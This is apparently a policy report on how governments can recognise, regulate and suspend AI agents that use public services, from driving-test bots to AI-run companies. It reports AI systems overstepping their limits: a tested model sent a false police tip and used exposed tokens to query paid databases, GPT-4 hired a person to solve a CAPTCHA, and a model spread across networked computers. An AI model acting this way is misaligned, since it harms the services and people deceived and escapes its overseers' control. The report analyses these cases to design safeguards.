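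If Anthropic had signed its test traffic and the police site had checked for signatures, the record for 18 July would have shown that the tip came from an AI company. The site could then have rejected the tip, or an officer could have called Anthropic the next day. The site could not have required signatures from everyone, because ordinary visitors do not have them, so signing would have depended entirely on Anthropic. Anthropic could have arranged it easily and had no reason to hide.

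Neither form took effect by itself, which limited the harm. A tip has to reach a detective before it can mislead an investigation, and a visa applicant normally has to pay a fee and attend an interview. Neither the police nor the State Department has explained exactly why these submissions went no further. A better-written tip with a plausible telephone number might have wasted several days of a detective's time.

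The sites had more control over their data, but some had protected it poorly. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. On a state agency's public dashboard, the model found a token that let it query a fee-based database without paying. Visitors can usually find any token that a public page relies on, so such a token should give access only to data the page already shows. An agency can enforce this limit on its own server without knowing whether the visitor is a person, and the limit would have blocked both queries.

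No site owner was the first to report any of the incidents. Both the police and the State Department had the submissions in their own systems but learned what they were from Anthropic. In response, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not make clear what penalties a company would face for failing to disclose an incident.

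A reporting duty can cover agents that no website has recognised, but it works only if the company knows what its models did. Anthropic had run these tests itself and could search its own records, but it still needed more than two months. It would find this much harder for an agent that a customer runs on a home computer. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that oversees AI systems, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic has cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

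### Driving tests at £500

Resellers have used undeclared bots to profit from British driving tests. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) charges £62 for a weekday test. IBTimes UK's *Driving Test Slot Booking Overhaul* reports that by November 2025 learners faced a backlog of 668,000 tests and an average wait of 21.8 weeks, and that resellers used bots to take available slots and sold them for up to £500. The bots used the official booking system, partly through accounts that the agency provided for driving instructors and other businesses.

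In June 2026 the agency announced that it had cancelled 450 tests and suspended thousands of accounts for booking misuse, according to *DVSA announces major crackdown on driving test booking misuse across UK* from driveJohnson's. Theory Test Pro's *DVSA crackdown is your driving test at risk of cancellation* puts the number of accounts at 4,034, each barred for 12 months. To find misuse, the agency looked for bookings made faster than a person could manage and for several tests paid for with one card.

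These numbers are small compared with the size of the service. The agency carried out 197,295 tests in July 2026, so the 450 cancelled tests equal about one for every 440 taken that month. The cancellations may have frightened other resellers, but they freed few slots. The signs of misuse can also point to innocent people, such as a father who pays for his twins' tests with the same card. A year's ban is a heavy penalty for someone wrongly identified in this way.

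In November 2025 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, also announced that only learners themselves would be able to book their tests. DVSA's *Driving test booking service consultation publishing the outcome and next steps* (2025) said this would stop other services from selling tests at inflated prices and reduce competition from bots. The agency acknowledged that the vast majority of instructors had used their accounts legitimately.

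The main change, on 12 May 2026, stopped instructors and businesses from booking, changing or cancelling car tests, or swapping tests between pupils, as DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* set out. They can still mark when they are unavailable. Learners now have to tick a declaration when they book, and DVSA has reduced the number of times they can change a test. Since 9 June, learners can move a test only to one of the three centres nearest to the original booking.

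Resellers relied on passing a slot from one learner to another, so a business that cannot swap learners has nothing to sell, however quickly its software can book. DVSA's *New driving test booking rules* reports that the agency suspended seven business accounts for breaking its terms after the rule change. These businesses were still running bots but had failed to book a single car test, so the rule was already working against them before the agency suspended their accounts.

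### Did waiting times fall?

DVSA's *Listening learning changing my first update to driving instructors* (2026) compares the position before and after the new rules:

| | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks until at least 10% of weekly appointments are available | 22.1 | 20.7 |
| Share of appointments still available to book | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Median wait between booking and taking a test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

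A learner who looked at the booking page in July was more likely to find a slot, but the median wait after booking rose by two weeks. The agency had expected this because it had closed the unofficial ways of finding an earlier test. Someone who bought a resold slot could take the test soon after booking, which lowered the median. Those learners now have to wait longer, and other people can have the early slots. The median also leaves out the weeks a learner spends looking for a slot, so it may make the old system seem better than it was.

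The improvement cannot be credited entirely to the new rules, because the agency was also carrying out more tests. The government's announcement, *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services*, reports more than 158,000 additional tests between June 2025 and March 2026, some conducted by military examiners. In April 2026 the agency had 1,604 full-time equivalent examiners, the most since 2018, according to Carwow's *DVSA driving test booking changes*. The agency carried out 26,452 more tests in July 2026 than a year earlier, a rise of about 15%. Extra tests on that scale could easily account for a fall of 1.4 weeks by themselves.

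Jervis reports in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* that the wait had fallen below 20 weeks by October. The government had hoped for seven weeks by summer 2026, but Alexander told MPs it was unlikely to meet that target, according to 5day. Bots made the shortage more expensive and less fair, but they did not create it, and removing them does not produce more examiners. The price of resold tests would be a better measure of the new rules than the wait. If that price has collapsed, the rules are working even though the queue is still long.

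Changing the rules worked better than looking for bots because the new rules applied equally to people and bots. They should also limit the damage from AI agents that work for learners. An agent that uses a learner's own login may look exactly like the learner, but it can only get a test in her name, near the place she first chose.

The speed of agents remains a problem, however. If half of all learners have agents that check for cancellations day and night, the other half will rarely find a cancelled slot. The agency could remove this advantage by offering each one to the learner who has waited longest.

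The new rules also make booking harder for learners who struggle with the website, because they can no longer leave it to their instructor. Some of them may now ask an AI agent instead, and if the agency treated that as a booking by a third party, they would have a good reason not to mention it.

### When does an operator declare?

An operator that has a choice will compare what it earns through each route. Let G be its gains from the official channel for agents and C the burdens of using it, such as enrolment, audits and record-keeping. Let H be its gains from using the public website undeclared, p the probability that the service detects this, and F the penalty. The operator declares when

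G − C > H − pF.

Suppose a company runs tax agents and works out these amounts per client per year. The official channel is worth €60 and costs €25 to use, which leaves €35. The public website is worth €50, a little less because changes to its pages sometimes break the agent. With a 5% chance of a €100 penalty, hiding is worth 50 − 5 = €45. The company therefore hides. The figures are invented, but they allow a comparison of the ways in which an authority might change its mind:

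| Change | Value of declaring | Value of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €35 | €45 | Hide |
| Faster service, worth €15 | €50 | €45 | Declare |
| Protection from fines for honest mistakes, worth €12 | €47 | €45 | Declare |
| Liability for declared operators only, costing €12 | €23 | €45 | Hide |
| Penalty raised to €400 | €35 | €30 | Declare |
| Ban on all agents, with the old penalty | None | €45 | Hide |
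| Extra confirmations on the public website, costing €15 | €35 | €30 | Declare |

Offering faster service to declared agents gives agents a reason to declare themselves even if the authority never detects hidden ones. For tax returns, this need not hurt anyone, since an instant receipt for one taxpayer does not delay another's. But if declared agents got first choice of driving test slots, people who book for themselves would lose those slots.

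Legal protection could mean that the authority does not fine a client for an honest mistake by a declared agent. This would matter most to cautious clients, who might then insist on an operator that declares its agents. Operators might become careless, so the authority would have to limit the protection to agents with a good record.

Liability can easily discourage operators from declaring their agents, which is the opposite of what is intended. If only declared operators have to pay for wrong returns, they are penalized for being easy to find. Applying the same rule to everyone only partly solves this, because undeclared agents are harder to trace. Suppose errors cost €12 per client, and investigators trace half of those made by undeclared agents. The declared operator pays €12 and the hidden one €6 on average, so the advantage of hiding grows from €10 to €16. There are good reasons to make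 operators pay for the harm they cause, but an authority that does so should offer something else in return for declaring.

The penalty needed to make a company prefer to declare its agent depends on the chance of detection. If that chance is 5%, the penalty must exceed €300, and at 1% it must exceed €1,500. The necessary penalty rises as agents become harder to distinguish from people. The penalty may also fall on the wrong party. A service that recognises only the account can punish only the account's owner, as when the DVSA bars a learner for a year, and the company loses at most one customer.

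A ban on all agents removes the official channel, so any operator that stays in business has to hide. In the example, the company would give up only if the penalty exceeded €1,000. The driving-test rules also banned third-party bookings, but they worked mainly by reducing H, since a business could no longer do anything useful with a slot. Extra confirmations on the tax website reduce H too, but they also burden everyone who files without an agent.

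The model assumes the operator has chosen whether to declare its agents, but Anthropic apparently never decided whether its test models should identify themselves to the police. For operators like that, the default matters more than any reward or penalty. If the software that runs agents signed their requests by default, even a careless operator would declare them.

Criminals, such as those behind the HMRC account fraud, are at the other extreme. No incentive will make them declare their agents, so an authority has to make hiding them less profitable.

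## Which harmful activities need the state's systems, and which do not?

An authority can make hiding unprofitable only if the criminal needs something from it. A false refund claim is worthless until a tax authority pays it, whereas someone who breaks into a hospital's computers needs nothing from the state. One can tell such cases apart by asking whether the harm would still happen if every state system refused the agent.

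| Harm | What it needs | If the state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| False tax refund or benefit claim | A public body that accepts the claim and pays | It fails |
| Sham company | An entry in a company register | It fails in that country, but may succeed in another |
| Bank account for a front company | A bank that relies on state records | It becomes harder |
| Hiring staff for a front company | Payroll registration, and workers who trust the employer | It becomes harder for formal jobs, but not for online piecework |
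| Cyberattack | An AI model, an internet connection and a poorly protected target | It still happens |
| Copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Access to a computer that holds them | It still happens |
| Online manipulation | Accounts on social networks | It still happens, unless the networks ask for an official identity |

Hiring does not always depend on the state, because some work can be arranged without a tax number. Denton recalls that in 2023 GPT-4 hired a person through the job site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

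A crime may also depend on the state at some stages but not others. A ransomware gang can break in, lock a hospital's files and demand cryptocurrency without dealing with any official. To buy a house with the money, it needs a bank account and an entry in the land register. Refusing these reduces the gang's profit, but the hospital has already lost its files. Refusal also does nothing to stop an attacker who wants to steal secrets or cause damage rather than make money.

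Governments can make an activity depend on their systems when it did not before, as India did by linking SIM cards to an identity check. A law that made social networks check official identities would make it more expensive to run thousands of fake accounts, but it would also end anonymous accounts for everyone else.

### Cyberattacks and copied models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and published advice on them in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that companies originally used to test their own defences. The agency says attackers have paired these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). One framework, Artex, was reportedly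 used to attack the European Commission in October.

Some attackers never have to file, register or prove anything to the government, so revoking every agent credential it has issued would not stop their attacks.

State interfaces still matter here as targets. According to Martin, the NCSC warns that an agent can find within minutes a forgotten key or unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency also says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the current frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect. As long as that remains true, rate limits and monitoring can help a tax authority protect itself, but they do not protect the hospital.

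Anyone can copy a model without stealing it if its developer has published the weights. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a network in four out of five trials. The researchers had made the break-in trivially easy, so the test shows that a model can install itself on new machines, but not that it can get past real defences. A copy on a hijacked computer does not rent premises, work for an employer or use a bank, so it would reach a control point only when it began to buy things or sell its work.

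### Can software control a company?

An agent that wants to trade openly has more use for the state. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, none of which software can do in its own name. Since 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that software can already control a US company. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form whose owners are called members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

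1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company does whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputes the last step. According to Bayern, Scherer thinks courts would not let a company continue after its only member left, even if the law's wording seemed to permit it, because legislators never intended that result.

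Under a model law that more than 20 states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019) points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the operating agreement can change or remove this default. Bayern also doubts that a court would get the chance to object. If a homeowner sells her house to such an LLC, she has no right to see its operating agreement, and it is unclear who could later challenge the sale.

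The founder can also avoid the disputed step by having two LLCs admit each other as members and then leaving both, so that each is the other's only member. Or the founder can remain a member under rules that make it practically impossible to overrule the software. Bayern adds that one cooperative person is enough, since everyone agrees that a company may have a single member. Scherer's objection therefore matters less in practice, because even if a court insisted on a member, the member could be someone who does nothing.

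Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and is alarmed by it. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, because nobody can imprison them. US states cannot tell which companies these are, since most states let people form companies anonymously and compete for the fees. A 2021 federal law was meant to make companies report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US, which leaves much of LoPucki's complaint standing.

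Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states have changed their law to accommodate businesses run entirely by code. In Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern describes new laws in Vermont and Wyoming as almost a safe harbour for his techniques.

Delaware, which has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, is considering a more controlled version. GovTech reports that its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an agent probably could not start an LLC there now because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, propose an "Artificial Intelligence Company" with an agent as its manager. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*,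 each company would have one member, a person or an organisation, who must fund it adequately. The member would lose limited liability by underfunding the company or using it for fraud. A committee that includes the attorney general and the chief justice would supervise the trial.

These conditions partly address LoPucki's worry, because the state would know which companies an agent manages. But if the member can be an organisation, that organisation could have nobody in charge, so the committee would have to trace every member back to a person. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that the draft exempts many of the companies' records from the state's freedom of information law, so the public might learn little from the trial. By 19 November nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature, but TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let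 AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee had already asked the governor for documents about it.

### A business with nobody in charge

Suppose an agent tries to run an online shop for phone cases in the US, using an open model on a rented server. Its founder gave it some cryptocurrency and then lost interest. The daily work is probably within its reach. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, where an agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff. The legal steps are harder:

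1. At the company registry, the agent files the papers through an online formation firm. Many US states do not ask who will own or control the company. A registry that verifies directors, as the UK's now does, would stop the agent until it found a person willing to pose as one.
2. At the identity check, the agent pays a student $500 to show her passport and her face to a camera. The check correctly confirms who she is. It cannot show that she will never make a decision for the company.
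3. For a tax number, the IRS asks for a responsible person who controls the company, and the agent enters the student's name. The shop needs the number to employ anyone, and banks and online marketplaces ask for it too.
4. At the bank, staff compare the student's documents with the company's papers and tax number. They ask what the business does and where its money comes from, and they can watch the account afterwards.

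The shop can then trade for most of the year without using a state system, until its tax return is due.

These four encounters may give little more protection than a single check. If each had an independent 20% chance of exposing the student, she would have a 59% chance of being caught at least once. But the tax authority and the bank may rely on the same passport, in which case a document that satisfies one will satisfy the other. The bank adds the most new evidence because it sees the money move. If it calls the student about a large payment and she has never heard of the supplier, it has good reason to close the account.

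Shutting down the legal business works fairly well, provided officials learn that nobody controls the shop. They can then cancel its tax number or ask a court to dissolve the company. The agent could keep selling for cryptocurrency, but it would lose card payments and probably most of its customers.

A cheated customer may also be able to sue the founder, but would have to find them first. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, notes that under a California law in force since January, a person who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

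### Foreign registers and borrowed names

The agent could also register its company abroad. US courts generally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so Bayern thinks one permissive state would be enough for the whole country.

Markovic describes a more aggressive scenario from Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In it, thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the US or the EU. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group goes to court, moves the assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. The companies risk only a fine or dissolution, whereas a human competitor who broke the law could go to prison.

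A country where a Marshall Islands company trades cannot dissolve it, but can refuse it a tax number or a licence. Hoel and Aguirre would also use the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, to cut such companies off from banks. This seems more promising than pursuing the companies individually, because forming a new company is much quicker than persuading a new bank to accept it.

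Their main demand is that every company have at least one identifiable human with real control over it. They have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human, or how far one country may restrict companies formed in another. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein disagree with this general approach and argue that giving AI systems some rights could make people safer.

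Estonia's e-Residency lets foreigners run an EU company from a distance. Unlike with an anonymous company, the state knows who holds the e-resident's card and can revoke it. Estonia checks each applicant's background, and applicants have normally had to collect their card in person and give fingerprints, which an agent cannot do. As with the American student, the weakness is that an e-resident can complete every check honestly and then hand the card and its PINs to someone else's software.

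Registers could make borrowed names more expensive by limiting how many companies one person may front. If the student charges a total of $500 and fronts 50 companies, each company pays $10 for her name. With a limit of five, each pays $100. But a limit in one country is easy to escape. If all 27 EU countries allowed five companies each and did not share their counts, she could front 135.

Making the named person answerable would probably raise the price more. If the student were liable for the company's unpaid taxes and had to confirm large payments with her own credential, she would want far more than $500. She might also start asking what the company does, which is the supervision Hoel and Aguirre want.

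### What the fight against money laundering has achieved

Governments have for decades relied on gatekeepers to fight money laundering. Banks, accountants and firms that form companies must identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Denton takes these rules as a model for controlling agents, but he gives no figures for how well they work.

In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. This is the best-known estimate, but it is rough and fairly old, and it leaves out the crimes that people never commit because the money would be too hard to hide. Still, it suggests that most people who try to launder money keep it.

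In an experiment for *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted companies with hidden owners. They wrote to more than 3,700 firms that form companies, in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in the US and Britain, so a country's reputation is a poor guide to how strictly its firms check identity.

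AI agents make this weakness worse because they can write to all 3,700 firms in an afternoon, whereas a person might give up after a few refusals. If 22% of firms ask for nothing, a customer who gets ten replies has about a 92% chance of finding at least one such firm.

Gatekeepers may also have reasons to ignore suspicious activity. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion from foreign customers passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank. Much of it was suspicious, and the branch earned good profits from these customers. A tax authority has less reason to be lenient because it does not earn fees from the agents it admits. A registry that competes for foreign companies has incentives closer to the bank's.

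### Payment networks, cloud providers and model developers

The state is only one of several gatekeepers that an agent may meet. The others have different strengths:

| | Reach | Speed of cut-off | Information held | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State systems | Legal acts in one country | Minutes for a credential, but often months for the decision | Legal identity and filings | None for the act itself, but there are other channels and other countries |
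| Payment networks | Most paid activity, across borders | Seconds for a payment | Payer, payee and amount | Another bank, cryptocurrency, or an operator who pays the bills |
| Cloud providers | Agents on rented servers | Minutes once staff decide | Customer account, computing use and traffic | Another provider, a home computer or a hijacked one |
| Model developers | Every use of a model on their own servers | Minutes once staff decide | Instructions and the model's output | Another developer, a reseller or an open model |

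Developers have the best evidence of what an agent is trying to do. A tax authority sees a plausible return, while the developer may have the message in which the user asked for false invoices. A developer can also block an agent that never uses a public service. But a banned customer can move to an open model or, as the NCSC's report shows, buy access from an illegal reseller.

Payment networks react fastest but have little information about what an agent is permitted to do. Denton gives the example of a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking him. The charge presumably looked like an ordinary grocery order to the card company.

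Cloud providers can stop an agent whatever its purpose, if they know which of their customers runs it. Chip makers are adding tools for this. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an NVIDIA platform that confines an agent to a sealed environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine it if it tries to leave. Denton points out that agents may run across several services and countries, so there is often no single off-switch. A small open model can also run on a home computer without a cloud provider.

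Model developers, cloud providers and government agencies each miss different kinds of misuse. A fraudster who runs an open model on a home computer avoids monitoring by the developer and the cloud provider, but still has to send a refund claim to the tax authority. A spy who uses a hosted model to break into a ministry never files anything with the government, but the developer can see the commands.

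Governments can use ordinary law to regulate private gatekeepers such as AI developers. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Requiring developers to have such safeguards will probably do more to prevent harms like cyberattacks than any rule about who may connect to a tax system.

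### What mutual recognition would take

Legitimate agents also need to use government services in other countries. Suppose a Singaporean company's agent has to file a tax return in Australia. To accept the agent's Singaporean credential, the Australian authority would first have to trust Singapore's identity checks as much as its own. It would also need the public keys of Singapore's register from a reliable source, such as an official list. Both countries would have to mean the same thing by "submit one return". If Singapore revoked the credential, Australia would have to learn of it within minutes.

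The countries would also have to agree on what happens after a mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a public register that shows that an agent has a responsible person but does not name them. The registrar would give out the name under its own country's law, so an Australian investigator could have to wait for a decision in Singapore. The paper leaves open which country's system should settle a disputed action when the parties come from different countries.

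Each country would need a way to stop recognising a partner country whose checks had become careless. This would be harder than excluding one company, because it would cut off thousands of honest businesses at once. The country with the weakest checks could therefore set the standard for all the others, as it can with EU wallet registrations.

### Registration as a condition of digital identity

In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), the registration scheme with no place for agents of unclear ownership. Its most practical idea is to build on national digital identity. A service would accept such an identity for an agent's transaction only if the agent was registered and linked to that identity. Governments could add agents to their existing identity laws. No scheme in force covers agents yet, although a draft law in Vietnam would extend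 electronic identity to software and link it to the owner. The paper suggests that Australia and Singapore could recognise each other's registered agents under their existing agreement on AI.

The rule would address only part of the problem with the phone-case shop. When the founder lost interest, nobody would renew the agent's credential, and every participating service would refuse the agent once the credential expired. But the rule would not stop the student from registering the agent as hers.

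The rule is much weaker against undeclared agents, because a service can demand registration only if it knows that an agent is acting.

*Law at the Speed of AI* compares the register with those for companies, vehicles and ships, which identify who is responsible for harm rather than prevent it. But many shipowners register in countries they have little connection with, and one of the largest ship registers belongs to the Marshall Islands, where Hoel and Aguirre expect to find their AI-run companies.

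The paper acknowledges that the benefit depends on how many agents register. Unregistered agents have fewer places to trade as more services participate, but their number grows when they copy themselves. The paper therefore recommends compulsory registration from the start, before unregistered agents become common. Estonia's experience suggests this would be difficult, because people there were already letting agents use their logins before the government had drafted its law.

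No one yet knows how many agents would have to register. A supercomputing facility is running simulations to compare the harm agents cause under AULA and under present controls, and the results will appear in a separate paper. The simulations will be most useful if some simulated agents log in as their owners, because that is the easiest way to avoid the register, and a model in which services always recognise agents would leave it out.

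## Who may shut an agent out, and what protects the people it acts for?

A private company can usually turn an AI agent away from its website without giving a reason. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, but customers who object can shop elsewhere. Taxpayers and benefit claimants can't go elsewhere, so if the state refuses their software, it has to leave them another workable way to file required returns or claim benefits they are entitled to. In Britain, nearly all VAT-registered businesses must file through software, so HMRC has to accept at least one program.

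### Suspending an adviser and suspending software

British law now sets out how HMRC may suspend a human tax adviser. Under the Finance Act 2026, anyone paid to deal with HMRC about another person's tax must register, with some exceptions. According to *Mandatory Tax Adviser Registration*, HMRC's manual for its staff, HMRC may suspend an adviser who no longer meets a condition of registration, such as being up to date with their own tax, or who has behaved below the standard HMRC expects. HMRC must normally give 30 days' notice, or 60 if the problem is unpaid tax or a missing return, during which the adviser can fix the problem or object.

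Cattell (2026), in *Mandatory registration as a tax adviser with HMRC*, explains how an adviser can challenge the decision. An HMRC team that wasn't involved in the decision can review it, usually within 45 days, and the adviser can also appeal to the tax tribunal. Meanwhile, the adviser can apply for temporary relief, which is permission to keep working for clients. HMRC must grant relief if the only problem is unpaid tax or a missing return. Otherwise, the adviser has to show that the business would fail without relief, and HMRC considers whether the challenge has any prospect of success.

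In *Registration of tax advisers*, a briefing for MPs, ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, objected to this last test because HMRC would be judging the strength of a case against itself. ICAEW also wanted the law to say that a suspension must be proportionate and reasonable. It understood that the government's drafters had left this out because HMRC already had to use its powers in that way. But if the Act included the requirement, an adviser could rely on it before the tribunal without having to argue general public law.

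The operator of an AI agent may have fewer protections than the adviser. HMRC says the Act exempts businesses that only provide tax or accounting software for a client to use. But the Act also treats filing a return electronically as an interaction with HMRC, according to the Law Society's *Ask the experts*. A company that sells the bakery a program for the bakery to run is probably exempt. A company that files the bakery's return from its own servers for a fee may have to register as a tax adviser, even if both companies use the same AI model.

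| | Registered tax adviser | Supplier of software only |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Finance Act 2026 | HMRC's terms of use |
| Notice of suspension | 30 or 60 days | None stated |
| Length | Up to 12 months for poor conduct; otherwise until the adviser meets the conditions | Temporary or permanent |
| Challenge | HMRC review and tax tribunal | None stated |

The terms of use are "not a legal relationship" between HMRC and the developer, so they offer no appeal if HMRC withdraws the access on which the developer's whole business depends, even though the developer can appeal against a £3,000 fine for faulty device data. The developer could ask a court for judicial review, where a judge decides whether HMRC acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. This is usually slower and more expensive than a tribunal, and the judge normally sends a bad decision back to HMRC instead of making a new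 one.

An authority needs the power to suspend a hijacked agent at once. Thirty days' notice is suitable for a careless adviser, but in that time the 500 identities in the earlier example could make about 3.6 million filings, at ten an hour each. The authority can still give reasons the same day, hear the operator within a few days, and let the suspension lapse unless someone senior confirms it.

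### Acting first in the United States

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has suspended private websites' access to the US federal health insurance marketplace without a long warning. CMS runs the marketplace, where people buy subsidised insurance, and approved private websites can connect to it. Appleby (2024) reported in August that CMS had blocked two of these sites, Benefitalign and Inshura, because of "anomalous activity". CMS had received more than 200,000 complaints in six months about brokers who enrolled people or switched their plans without permission. InsuranceNewsNet's *Feds suspend ACA marketplace access to companies* reports that the suspension letter cited "credible allegations of misconduct".

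According to CMS (2024), the group behind the companies had lost its connection once before and had admitted that brokers submitted false Social Security numbers. It regained access in 2019. In October 2022 CMS suspended TrueCoverage, which trades as Inshura, for failing to verify consumers' identities, and later lifted that suspension too.

Both companies sued. Benefitalign's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) states that its platform handled at least 1.2 million applications in the previous enrolment season, making it the second-largest channel. TrueCoverage's *Amended Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Request for Expedited Hearing* (2024) argues that the decision was arbitrary, violated the constitutional right to due process, and made it harder for consumers to get affordable plans and help with existing ones.

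These arguments rest on well-established rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important fact or gave no sensible reason. The Act also requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence, unless the holder acted wilfully or the public interest requires faster action. To decide what due process requires, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for haste.

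The earlier suspensions strengthen CMS's case for acting quickly. "Anomalous activity" could justify a short pause, but it is too vague for a company to answer, so it doesn't justify a long suspension. CMS also acted before the main enrolment season, which starts in November. The same order in December would have affected many more people who had done nothing wrong.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. A claimant who cannot renew a benefit without an agent loses the money if the agent is blocked, even though blocking an agent is not the same as stopping a payment. An office that blocks an agent should therefore keep paying the agent's users until they have had a fair chance to renew another way.

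### Evidence of fraud in European law

When a national authority applies EU rules, such as those on VAT, it generally has to hear the person before deciding against them, give reasons and choose a measure no harsher than necessary. In the *Ablessio* case (2013), Latvia's tax authority had refused to give a company a VAT number because the company seemed to lack the staff and equipment to do business, and because its owner had obtained numbers for other companies that never traded. The EU's Court of Justice held that these facts alone did not justify the refusal. The authority needed objective evidence for suspecting that this company would use the number for fraud.

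A business run largely by AI agents may have few staff and little equipment, but under *Ablessio* a tax authority could not refuse it a VAT number for that reason alone. A court would probably let the authority set stricter security conditions for access to an interface for software, as long as they applied to everyone, because the business can do without the interface if another route works.

The authority may also want to suspend agents automatically, since officials cannot watch every request. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. An automatic pause of a few hours should cause little difficulty, but an official should decide whether to extend it past a deadline.

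### Returns that an agent did not finish

A suspension should not undo returns that the authority has already accepted. HMRC says the terms of its online services give an accepted online return the same legal validity as a signed paper one. If the authority suspects that some of the earlier returns are wrong, it can check them individually, as it would if the clients had filed on paper.

An unfinished return is a bigger problem, because a suspended British adviser is not allowed to complete it by phone, post or any other channel. The client has to file it or find someone else, but might not find out in time. HMRC requires an adviser who has failed a registration condition to tell clients only if the suspension lasts more than 30 days, and then allows another 30 days to do it.

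Suppose the bakery is British and HMRC suspends its adviser on 1 October. The VAT return for July to September is due on 7 November, but the adviser has until 29 November to tell the director. The director could therefore be three weeks late while the adviser is still within the time allowed to tell her. She might avoid a penalty by showing that she had a reasonable excuse, but only after missing the deadline.

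ICAEW thinks clients hear too *early*, because an adviser may win an appeal after losing all their business. Both problems would be smaller if HMRC wrote to the clients itself on the first day, told them only that the adviser could not file for now, and extended their deadlines. HMRC could easily do this for an agent's operator, because the mandates list the operator's clients. HMRC's terms also require developers to let customers export their data, which would help the director take her records to another operator.

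The risk of penalties is greater when the authority blocks a client's own account. HMRC acknowledges that such a block could disrupt filing and expose taxpayers to penalties. An authority that stops someone from filing should not fine them for filing late, unless they knowingly took part in a fraud.

### The case for a right to use an agent

Boulos wants US law to give people access to their own data and to the systems they depend on, with whatever tools they choose. He argues that private companies now control much of daily life online and use AI to raise fares or hold people's attention. An agent that serves its user's interests could compare fares across airlines or filter a social media feed, but the companies can ban it in their terms of service. Competition law helps only against monopolies, whereas the whole industry denies access. Discrimination law doesn't help because the companies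 shut out everyone's agents alike. He concludes that people need a specific right of access. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

He is writing about private platforms, but his argument is stronger for public services because people have no alternative to them. It is also weaker in some ways, because a tax authority does not earn more by confusing taxpayers, and courts can already review its decisions. An agent can also do more damage in a company register than in a social media feed. A right to use an agent in public services would therefore need conditions, such as a mandate and a secure credential, and the state would have to justify any condition that many people cannot meet.

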